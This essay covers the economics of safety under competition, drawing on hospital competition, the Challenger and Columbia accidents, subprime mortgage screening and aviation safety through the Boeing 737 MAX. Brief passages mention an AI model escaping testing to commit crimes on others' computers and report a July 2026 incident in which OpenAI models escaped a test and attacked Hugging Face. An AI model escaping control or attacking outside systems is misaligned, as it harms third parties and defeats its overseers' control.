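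Askell and colleagues also give reasons to think their analysis is too pessimistic. Firms usually interact repeatedly, so one that cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow, and this can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem. Being first may also bring little advantage, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Firms would then have little reason to cut corners to get ahead. Askell and colleagues say they are analysing scenarios in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage, not predicting that AI development will be like that.

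They also concede that real firms do not simply choose between being careful and being fast. A company may spend too little on safety because it failed to foresee the consequences. If an agreement is vague, nobody can tell exactly when a company has broken it, so its rivals cannot respond. A chief executive may also sincerely promise rivals a level of care that supervisors in her own company don't reward.

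Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers have made safety failures expensive for established industries, which raises the lowest level of safety that competition can push firms to. Industries can do some of this themselves. US nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice, and the chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties, which fits the example, where firms with a small L need enforcement.

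Competition law can make it risky for AI companies to cooperate on safety. Competitors who agree to delay a product may appear to be restricting output, and those who compare test results may be sharing commercially sensitive information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of an antitrust case may deter AI companies from cooperating, even if they would win. Anthropic asked in 2024 for official guidance on what is allowed. Felstead wants legal protection for activities such as joint testing, reporting near-misses to one another, and pausing development when a model crosses an agreed threshold. But an agreement to slow down can also protect the companies' profits, so any exemption would need to be narrow.

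### When customers, courts and insurers reward care

Economists have serious reasons to expect competition to favour safety. If buyers can tell which products are safe, they will avoid the dangerous ones or pay less for them. An accident damages the maker's reputation, exposes it to lawsuits and may raise its insurance premium. In the two-firm example, these effects increase L or reduce the fast firm's chance of taking the prize. When rival products are close substitutes, firms may even spend more on safety than it is worth to win each other's customers.

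Competition is more likely to make firms careful when their accidents hurt customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes these accidents from those that hurt outsiders. An AI system that invents facts annoys the people who pay for it, so companies have a strong commercial reason to fix the problem. A model that escapes during testing and commits crimes on other people's computers may not hurt any customers. A buyer could fully understand that danger and still choose the product, because someone else bears the risk.

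Reputation protects outsiders only if customers, staff or officials punish a firm for harming those outsiders. Firms in the same industry can also share a reputation. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the whole US nuclear industry suffered, and its members came to see themselves as "hostages of each other". That gave them a reason to police one another. But before an accident, a shared reputation tempts each firm to rely on the others' care and spend less on its own safety.

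Liability law is more direct, since it makes the firm pay the people it has hurt, whether or not they are customers. But victims must show who caused the harm, which is hard when the harm is spread over millions of people or several companies contributed to it. Future generations cannot sue. A firm can also avoid paying part of the damages by going bankrupt, and lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof".

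Insurance can avoid the bankruptcy problem by charging firms for the risk in advance. Suppose the law requires each firm in the example to carry cover of 500 for harm to outsiders, and the insurer can tell a fast firm from a careful one. A fair premium for the fast firm's 10% risk is 50, while the careful firm pays nothing. A firm never gains more than 40 by going fast, so both firms choose care. The insurance has to be compulsory, because a firm that expects to avoid paying for the harm has no reason to insure against it.

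However, insurance weakens the motive for care by moving losses to the insurer, an effect known as moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting the business, or refusing cover to firms that ignore safety standards. They don't always succeed, and have sometimes underpriced cover to win business, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper or hide information. The operators of Three Mile Island had liability insurance before the 1979 accident.

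Trout concludes that insurance can add the most where accidents are rare, very large and harmful to outsiders, because the market does least there. For AI companies he proposes compulsory cover for catastrophes, ideally from a single insurer that the companies own jointly. Such an insurer would have no stake in which customer wins the race, so it could set a minimum standard for all of them. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although it did not fund the research. His proposal depends on someone being able to price disasters that have never happened. Existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, so much of this risk is uninsured by default.

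### Firms that are running out of money

The risk of bankruptcy also affects care, because a firm that fails loses its future profits as well as its present assets, so its owners want it to survive. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the effect of this motive depends on what is most likely to bankrupt the firm. If the main threat is a lawsuit, the firm may take more care than society needs. If it is poor sales, the firm takes even less care than one would expect from its limited assets alone.

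A start-up might have a 30% chance of running out of money this year and a 1% chance of a ruinous accident. Suppose three months of extra testing would halve the accident risk but raise the chance of running out of money to 32%. The start-up's chance of surviving the year would fall from about 69% to 68%. For an established firm with the same accident risk, the testing might raise the chance of running out of money only from 1% to 1.2%, so its chance of survival would rise from 98.0% to 98.3%. The start-up's managers could therefore decide against the testing even if they cared just as much about safety as the established firm's managers.

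Evidence from other industries is consistent with this. Studies have found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with low profit margins, including airlines. This does not confirm the model, because tight budgets could explain the pattern without any survival motive.

Trout applies the argument to AI start-ups, which in 2025 were growing fast and losing money. By one estimate he cites, OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024. On the figures he had in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have paid a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, but several start-ups could not. Yet he came to think that companies' inability to pay such judgments was not the industry's main problem. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because they probably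 worry more about falling behind than about an unlikely lawsuit. This is his judgment of their motives, which he has not measured directly.

Many specialists share the worry about competition. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if companies and governments added no further safeguards. These figures are opinions about the future, given in late 2025, not measured frequencies.

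### Hospitals, restaurants and polluters

Studies of ordinary markets have found that competition makes firms more careful in some cases and less careful in others. England's National Health Service (NHS) is a particularly useful case because the government introduced competition between hospitals twice, under different rules.

In the 1990s, public bodies bought care from hospitals and bargained over price. Burgess, Gossage and Propper, in *Competition and Quality*, compared death rates after heart attacks across areas and over time, and found that more competition appeared to go with worse care. An earlier study involving Propper had found a small effect in the same direction. The version published in 2008 offered the explanation that hospitals facing competition had shortened waiting times, which buyers could see, at the expense of quality, which they could not. The engineer with an output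 bonus has the same incentive to neglect work that isn't measured.

In 2006 the government introduced fixed prices for hospitals and gave patients the right to choose from five hospitals, according to NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, studied 162 hospitals before and after the reform. They used difference-in-differences to test whether results improved more where patients had more real choice. Patients in those areas were less likely to die and left hospital sooner, at no extra cost. In a market that was 10% less concentrated, deaths within 30 days of a heart attack were about 3% lower in relative terms. Propper worked on both studies, so the contrast is unlikely to reflect a researcher's preference for one answer.

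Fixed prices did not help every patient. *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2021) used a similar design to examine planned operations. Hospitals with more rivals reduced quality and increased waiting times for hip and knee replacements. The likely reason is that hospitals lost money on these operations at the regulated prices, so they had little to gain by attracting more patients.

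In the United States, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared older heart-attack patients in areas with different levels of hospital competition. By 1991, patients in the least competitive areas were 1.46 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the most competitive areas. Together, the hospital studies suggest that competition improves care when prices are fixed at a level that makes good care worth providing, and can harm it when hospitals compete on something easier to see than the quality of care.

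Restaurant hygiene grades may make competition safer by informing customers, but the early evidence for this was weaker than it seemed. Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to display grades in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the area with the rest of California and reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20%. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found that better data did not support the result. A huge salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades appeared, and illness then also fell in neighbouring counties that had made no change.

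Patients and diners are customers, so none of these studies measures harm to outsiders. Pollution is a closer example, but the evidence on it is thin. Trout cites a 1986 study that found more investment in pollution control where a few firms dominated an industry, which would suggest that competition reduces care, but later work contradicted that finding. The claim about bankruptcy has better support. Judson Boomhower reported in 2019 that after Texas required oil and gas producers to take out bonds against environmental damage, some of the smallest producers left the industry and environmental outcomes improved. The remaining producers still competed, but they could no longer rely on bankruptcy to avoid paying for the clean-up.

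## Why do warnings fail when responsibility is divided?

Even a firm with every financial reason to be careful can overlook a danger that several of its employees have noticed. Suppose ten engineers at the pump company, instead of one, see the odd test result. All ten would like someone to report it, since a recall would hurt them all. But whoever reports it will face an annoyed manager and weeks of extra work, so each hopes that one of the others will.

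### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses this situation as a game. Each of N people decides whether to speak up without knowing what the others will do. If at least one person speaks, everyone gains U, but each person who speaks loses K, which is smaller than U. If nobody speaks, nobody gains anything.

A player should speak if everyone else will stay silent, and stay silent if anyone else will speak. If the players are all alike and cannot coordinate, each stays silent with the same probability, q. They would leave the choice to chance only if speaking and silence were equally good for them. Speaking brings U − K for certain. Silence brings U unless the other N − 1 people are silent too, which has probability q^(N−1). Setting the two equal gives

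U − K = U × (1 − q^(N−1))

so q^(N−1) = K/U, which is equivalent to the formula that Diekmann (1993) gives. The chance that all N people stay silent is then

q^N = (K/U)^(N/(N−1))

If a person who speaks up loses a fifth of what each person gains from the warning, K/U is 0.2. The chance that nobody speaks is then 0.2², or 4%, with two people and 0.2^(10/9), or about 17%, with ten.

| People | Each stays silent (cost 1/5) | Nobody speaks (cost 1/5) | Nobody speaks (cost 1/20) |
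|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 98% | 20% | 4.9% |

Reducing what people lose by speaking up helps a great deal. A group of ten is slightly less likely to stay silent than a group of two if each of the ten would lose a twentieth of what they gain from a warning and each of the two would lose a fifth. Letting several people volunteer when only one of them will have to act helps less. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, showed that the chance of nobody acting still rises with the size of the group under this arrangement.

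The company could also name one engineer who must report odd results. For each player, the game has an equilibrium in which that player speaks and the rest stay silent, but a group usually needs some coordination to reach one. The named engineer would get U − K, the same as her expected payoff without the rule. The other nine would get U, so the rule makes nobody worse off.

The model assumes everyone has noticed the problem and would lose the same amount by acting on it. Real groups include bolder people, and *Let George Do It* points out that many large groups overcome the dilemma.

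### Seizures, smoke and street fights

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané staged an emergency to test for diffusion of responsibility. Students sat in separate rooms, talking over an intercom, and heard what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Among those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were.

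The other listeners were recordings. If they had been real people and equally reluctant to help, the chance that at least one of the five would help in time would have been about 84% (1 − 0.69⁵). The victim would have been about as safe with five listeners as with one. The model, by contrast, predicts that a larger group is more likely to do nothing at all.

Later research has cast doubt on how general the bystander effect is. Research on the effect began after Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York in 1964, supposedly while 38 neighbours watched without helping. In 2007 Rachel Manning, Mark Levine and Alan Collins found that the evidence did not support that story. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined the available experiments and found a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues later studied security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three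 countries. Someone intervened in about nine out of ten, and help was more likely when more people were present.

An odd test result is harder to recognise as a problem than a street fight, so another of Latané and Darley's experiments is closer to the engineers' situation. Smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. People who are unsure whether something is wrong look to see whether others seem worried, and in an office everyone may be doing this at once.

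Divided responsibility also makes it harder to assign blame afterwards. Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He wanted to judge each official by what they did and knew, rather than blame only the person at the top or blame everyone equally.

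People who expect to escape blame have less reason to speak up. If the ten engineers in the model knew that an inquiry would find out who had stayed silent, and this doubled what each would lose if nobody spoke, the chance of them all staying silent would fall from 17% to about 8%.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters that two rubber O-rings were meant to seal. Morton Thiokol had built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed them. Both organisations knew the gas was damaging the rings. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers had noted erosion of the primary rings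 on 14 of the previous 24 missions.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records to find out why the flights had continued, and summarises her findings in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997). The engineers had expected no damage. When some appeared, they analysed it, concluded that the second ring would hold if the first failed, and judged the risk acceptable. That judgment became the starting point for the next one. Each later decision seemed routine, but together they greatly widened what the team would accept. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

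The warnings were easy to discount. After some flights with ring damage, the engineers found a cause, such as a piece of lint on a ring, and several flights without damage followed. The worst damage up to that time came in January 1985, after three very cold nights. The engineers suspected the cold but had no proof, and did not expect such weather again. From mid-1985, erosion occurred on every flight. By then the engineers had adopted a new procedure for positioning the rings that made erosion more likely, so they took the damage as a sign that they understood the joint.

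NASA's demand for rigorous numbers also worked against caution. As long as the data seemed to show that the boosters were safe, engineers could not delay the schedule for more tests on a hunch. On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. They had too little data on colder seals to prove their case, and NASA's managers were not persuaded. Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, it was 36°F at liftoff. The engineers had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, when the lack of data on cold seals should have been a reason to wait.

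Information also got lost between the units. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that since December 1982 NASA had classed the rings as a part that had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed. Yet the engineers still relied on the second ring. In July 1985 the booster programme came under a launch constraint, which barred flights until someone resolved or waived the problem. Marshall's booster manager waived it for six consecutive flights. Officials at the top two levels of the launch review knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. The evening before the launch, another Marshall manager decided not to tell them about Thiokol's objection. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

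Several engineers did speak up before the *Challenger* launch, so the volunteer's dilemma does not fully explain what went wrong. Thirty-four people took part in the teleconference, but none of them had the final say. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative either. Naming someone to raise the alarm would not have been enough without a rule that the alarm must reach whoever could stop the launch.

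### Did the managers know?

Vaughan's research convinced her that the launch was a mistake and not misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine that she had expected to find what many people concluded from the Commission's findings, that Marshall's managers were amoral calculators who knew the danger and put the schedule first. But the managers had followed NASA's rules for launch decisions throughout, and the Thiokol engineers who objected that evening had themselves recommended flying on earlier missions with damaged rings. If the managers had thought the morning launch unsafe, they could have waited until the afternoon, when the forecast was for 40 to 50°F.

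The last argument is weaker than it looks, since the afternoon would still have been colder than Thiokol's recommended limit. The Presidential Commission also found that NASA had played down the joint problems in management briefings and reports as the problems grew worse. NASA may have done this out of sincere confidence or to avoid trouble. But Vaughan's account, unlike the calculator theory, explains why the engineers closest to the O-rings kept approving flights for years when they had little to gain from a disaster.

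The two explanations call for different remedies. A heavier penalty may deter a manager who knows she is risking lives, but it will do little to deter one who thinks the flight is safe, because she does not expect to be penalised. To change her decision, the organisation has to change what counts as evidence of safety, for example by requiring a new justification each time a part behaves in a way its designers did not predict.

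### Drifting towards an unseen boundary

In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed a more general model, in which an organisation moves within three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, gives its staff more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers look for savings and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both pressures push the organisation away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. People feel the costs and the workload every day, but they may not learn where the third boundary is until they have an accident.

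The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has developed this into a theory of drift. As Barkett and colleagues describe it, each small adaptation makes the next easier to rationalise. Past success encourages the drift, even when much of that success was luck. If every shuttle flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of completing 24 flights without one would still be about 38% (0.96²⁴).

NASA also seems to have become less inclined to record problems as its successes accumulated. Sedlar and colleagues describe a study by Robin Dillon and others, which found that anomaly reports declined in the years before *Challenger* and again before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Dillon and her co-authors thought staff had stopped treating some problems as anomalies and had probably not solved them. *Columbia* was lost after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had come loose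 on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA had moved the problem to a lower category of concern a few months before the accident.

Barkett and colleagues, who compare AI companies with Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes, point to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They cite the review by Sedlar and colleagues of 33 studies in healthcare, oil and gas, aviation, rail and other high-risk industries to show that drift occurs in many industries. In one plausible example from the review, train drivers had come to interpret signals in ways that let trains move faster but made passing a stop signal more likely. In another, new protective equipment sometimes encouraged people to skip older precautions, much as NASA's engineers relied on the second ring.

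But the review cannot show how common the process is. Sedlar and colleagues searched for papers that already used terms such as "normalization of deviance", so they were almost certain to find the idea in every industry. Twenty-one of the studies relied on secondary data, and seven others were case studies. One researcher coded the texts, and the team did not formally assess the quality of the studies. They call their model of the process preliminary and untested.

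### Cases chosen because they ended in disaster

Nearly all of these cases attracted attention because something went badly wrong. Imagine 1,000 engineering projects, of which 10 end in disaster, and suppose inquiries find that staff had accepted repeated warnings in 9 of the 10. The significance of this finding depends on the 990 projects that nobody investigated. If staff also accepted repeated warnings in 90% of those, the disaster rate is 1% whether or not they did so, and the inquiries have only found a normal feature of engineering. If staff did so in only 10% of them, the disaster rate is 8.3% where they accepted warnings and 0.1% elsewhere.

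Participants in the debate before the *Challenger* launch made the same kind of error. They compared the temperatures of only the flights with heat-damaged O-rings, which included both cold and warm flights, and saw no clear pattern. The Presidential Commission later plotted the undamaged flights as well. The type of joint that failed had shown damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

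Hindsight is a separate problem, because people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was, as Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975. Vaughan tried to avoid this by reconstructing events in order, using what the engineers knew at each point. This makes her account of *Challenger* more credible, but it doesn't correct for selection bias. She also writes that the same mistake could happen in any organisation, which a single case cannot establish.

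A better test would start with projects chosen without regard to how they ended. Researchers who did not know the outcomes would use documents written at the time to judge whether staff had repeatedly accepted unexpected results. They would then compare failure rates between the projects where staff had done so and those where they had not. Because disasters are rare, they might have to count lesser failures. NASA's records would be a good place to begin, since the shuttle flew with many accepted anomalies that never destroyed it.

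In 2008 Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported experiments in which people who had learned of near misses made riskier choices than people who had not. This supports the idea that near misses make people more confident, but it does not show how often that confidence leads to an accident.

### Mortgages that were easy to sell

Mortgage lending is easier to study because there are millions of loans, most of which end well. It also divides responsibility through securitisation, in which a lender sells its loans to a buyer that bundles them into securities for investors. A lender that expects to sell a loan has less reason to check the borrower carefully, since someone else will bear most of any loss.

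Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, looked for this effect among US subprime mortgages, which went mostly to riskier borrowers. They argued that investors followed a rule of thumb that made them more willing to buy loans to people with credit scores of at least 620. Someone who scores 621 is almost the same risk as someone who scores 619, but a lender could sell the 621 borrower's loan more easily. If loans just above 620 defaulted more often than loans just below it, the likely reason would be that lenders had checked those borrowers less carefully.

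Keys and colleagues studied more than a million loans made between 2001 and 2006. They concentrated on loans for which lenders asked for little proof of income, because the lender's own inquiries mattered most for these loans and buyers could not see how thorough those inquiries had been. More than twice as many of these loans entered the securities market with credit scores just above 620 as with scores just below it. The loans just above 620 also defaulted more often within two years, by half a percentage point to one point, compared with an average rate of 5%. Among loans with full paperwork, they found a similar jump in sales at a score of 600 but no significant difference in defaults.

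In *Securitization and moral hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman (2014) trace the cutoffs to guidelines for lenders rather than for buyers. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large government-sponsored mortgage buyers, told lenders to examine applicants with credit scores below 620 with particular care. Most lenders used software that applied the same cutoff. Lenders would therefore have checked applicants just above 620 less thoroughly than those just below, even for loans they meant to keep.

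The two explanations make different predictions about the share of loans that lenders sold. If easier sales caused the laxity, that share should jump at 620. Keys and colleagues could not check this with their main data, which included only sold loans. Bubb and Kaufman's data also included loans that lenders kept. Among ordinary-sized loans made from 2003 to 2007, the default rate rose by 3.3 percentage points at the cutoff, from 23.2%, but the share sold fell by 0.6 points. The cutoff also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after private buyers had left the market.

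Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets, one supplying Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the other private buyers. Bubb and Kaufman (2011) answered in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules* that 18% of the loans in their sample had moved between the two kinds of owner. They also pointed to one lender's figures, in which the share of loans sold rose by only 1.7 percentage points as the default rate rose by 10 points from about 12%. The change in sales could hardly have caused such a large rise in defaults. Using data on both sold and bank-held loans, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) still maintained in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* that securitisation had affected checks on subprime loans with little paperwork.

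Bubb and Kaufman's explanation of the cutoff seems more convincing, because lenders had a reason to change their checks at 620 whether or not they planned to sell the loans. Selling loans may still have made lenders careless in other ways. Their explanation also suggests that dividing responsibility doesn't have to ruin the checks. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not make the loans, but they got lenders to follow their rules through contracts, software, audits and the threat to stop buying loans.

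Other evidence from the same market fits the amoral calculator explanation better than gradual drift. *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?* (Griffin and Maturana, 2016) examined securitised loans outside the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac system for signs of misreporting, such as an undisclosed second mortgage or an inflated valuation. About 48% of the loans had at least one sign, and these were 51% more likely to fall into arrears. *Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin, 2021) reviews the research and concludes that the banks that packaged the loans knowingly misreported important facts about them. Misreporting was about as common among loans with full paperwork as among those with little, so demanding more documents would probably not have prevented it.

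## How did aviation become so safe, and why did the 737 MAX still fail?

Flying may have become so safe partly because plane crashes become public within hours, whereas careless mortgage lending can go unnoticed for years. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that a passenger's chance of being killed fell from 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, roughly halving every decade, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

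The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board. One crash can change a year's figures, so averages over several years are more informative. Airlines had one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–25, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–16.

Barnett credits better technology, such as collision-avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of two US agencies. His study measured the trend but did not test these explanations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. The NTSB cannot make rules or punish anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists this as one reason companies cooperate with its investigators.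 If an investigation reveals a dangerous defect, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires the owners of every affected aircraft to inspect or repair it.

Differences between countries suggest that institutions matter, but the pattern is inconsistent. In 2018–22 the death rate per boarding was 36.5 times as high in the countries with the worst records as in those with the best, although airlines everywhere fly many of the same aircraft. Worse airports and less money for maintenance in poorer countries may also explain some of the gap. IATA found that governments had properly completed only 63% of the required accident reports for 2019–23. African countries completed the smallest share, 19%, and African airlines have the highest accident rate. But Russia and its neighbours completed the largest share, 81%, and their airlines' accident rate in 2025 was twice the world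 average.

### Reporting a near miss to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. According to AOPA, a US pilots' association, the FAA created the Aviation Safety Reporting System because the crash investigation revealed this lack of information sharing.

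NASA runs a confidential system for reporting aviation hazards, which the FAA funds. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else to report hazards to NASA. Analysts, including active and retired pilots and retired controllers, read the reports. They send the strip of paper with the reporter's name back to the reporter and delete other identifying details. Wei and Heim argue that people trust NASA with these reports because it does not regulate airlines. The FAA (2021) says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

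Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies through another aircraft's path. If she reports the mistake to NASA, the FAA is not allowed to use her report to take action against her. The FAA might still learn of the mistake from a controller and find that she broke the rules. Even then, it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*. Her mistake must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. And she must have sent her report within ten days of the event, or of when she should have known about it. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the name attached.

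In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, the system makes speaking up less risky and adds a private reward for it, but it also lets some careless people escape punishment. Wei and Heim found few reporting systems in any industry that try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because fear of a fine keeps people quiet. Voluntary reports also cannot show how common a hazard is, since a rise may only mean that more people are willing to report it.

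### What a crash costs the companies

*Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of the evidence, also found that the market's penalties for airlines and aircraft makers after crashes were surprisingly mild. In one study of 62 fatal accidents, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the next trading day. Another study estimated that an airline at fault lost about 2.3% of its share value over two days, and that higher insurance premiums explained between a third and a half of the loss. Before 1978, a crash had almost no effect on demand for the airline's flights. After that, airlines may have lost about 10% to 15% of one month's traffic following a crash, but this estimate rests on only 13 accidents.

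Aircraft makers sometimes lost more. When a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979 and killed 273 people, shares in its maker, McDonnell Douglas, fell by about 10% in four days, and by another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. After another DC-10 crashed in 1989, one in three travellers who would normally have flown on one avoided it for two weeks, but most of the effect had gone within two months, and the maker's shares barely moved. Rose therefore suspects that investors in 1979 were reacting more to the regulator than to lost reputation. If so, pressure from investors depends partly on the regulator being willing to ground planes.

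### Do airlines cut safety when money is short?

If safety costs money, less profitable airlines should have more accidents. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested this with data on 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's operating profit margin with its accidents in the following year, because a crash can reduce profits in the year it happens. She also allowed for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the improvement in safety over time.

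Rose found that a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights, or one fewer accident in every four million flights. The basic estimate was only marginally significant, but it became larger and more precise when she compared each airline's more and less profitable years. This makes it less likely that good management explains both the higher profits and the fewer accidents. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines. She found no clear effect among the largest, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or because the FAA watched them more closely.

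Peter Madsen found a different pattern in 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents. According to BYU, his university, the risk of an accident was highest when an airline was very close to its profit target. The risk fell by 7% for every 10% that profits were above or below the target. Madsen suggests that people take risks to reach a goal they have almost reached, often without realising it. The students in the word game behaved similarly when they had just missed their goal.

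The two findings can both be true, because Rose measured how profitable an airline was and Madsen measured how far it was from its target. A struggling airline may have a low target and be about to meet it. Managers and staff may also react differently to a bad year. INSEAD, a business school, describes research suggesting that top managers become more cautious about buying and selling aircraft when profits are poor, while people lower down may look for savings without seeing the danger. None of these researchers could assign profits at random, so something they didn't measure might explain part of each pattern.

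In 1978 the US government stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes but kept its safety rules, which made it possible to test whether price competition makes airlines careless. Rose reports that the accident rate was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. The rate had been falling since the 1950s, so a better test is whether the fall slowed. She found no significant change in the trend, though the rates for 1987–90 were slightly above it. Accidents that began with an equipment failure, the kind one would expect from reduced maintenance, fell by 71%.

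Between 1979 and 1986, a passenger's risk of death was 1 in 870,000 flights on airlines that had entered the market after deregulation, and 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. The new airlines' figure came from only three fatal crashes, one each at three of the 19 airlines. Most studies found that new airlines' overall accident rates were no worse than those of established airlines.

Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, used data from a longer period and found that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978. That conflicts with Rose's result for the first decade, though changes in which airlines and events the statistics cover could explain some of the difference. Deaths are a clearer measure, and they have kept falling. Safety rules probably helped. In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules for small commuter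 airlines, and their passenger death rate then fell by more than half. Price competition seems to have done little damage to safety while a regulator enforced a minimum standard.

### The decisions behind the 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Together they killed 346 people. Airlines had been flying the MAX for less than two years and had fewer than 400 of them, so both crashes happened in well under a million flights.

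Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the A320neo, a version of Airbus's best-selling airliner with more efficient engines, which Airbus announced in December 2010. Boeing could either design a new aircraft or put new engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. Barkett and colleagues explain that modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper. But the new engines were larger and sat differently on the wing, which changed how the plane handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down automatically.

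Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move their existing 737 pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training. In June 2013 Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS as part of an existing function to avoid extra certification work and pilot training, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote this report after receiving about 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen official interviews.

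MCAS was originally designed to act only in sharp manoeuvres at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and the g-force were high, and it could move the horizontal tail by no more than 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights showed handling problems at low speed too, Boeing's engineers removed the g-force condition and let MCAS move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could move the tail again. The FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed did not know about this larger role, and they agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

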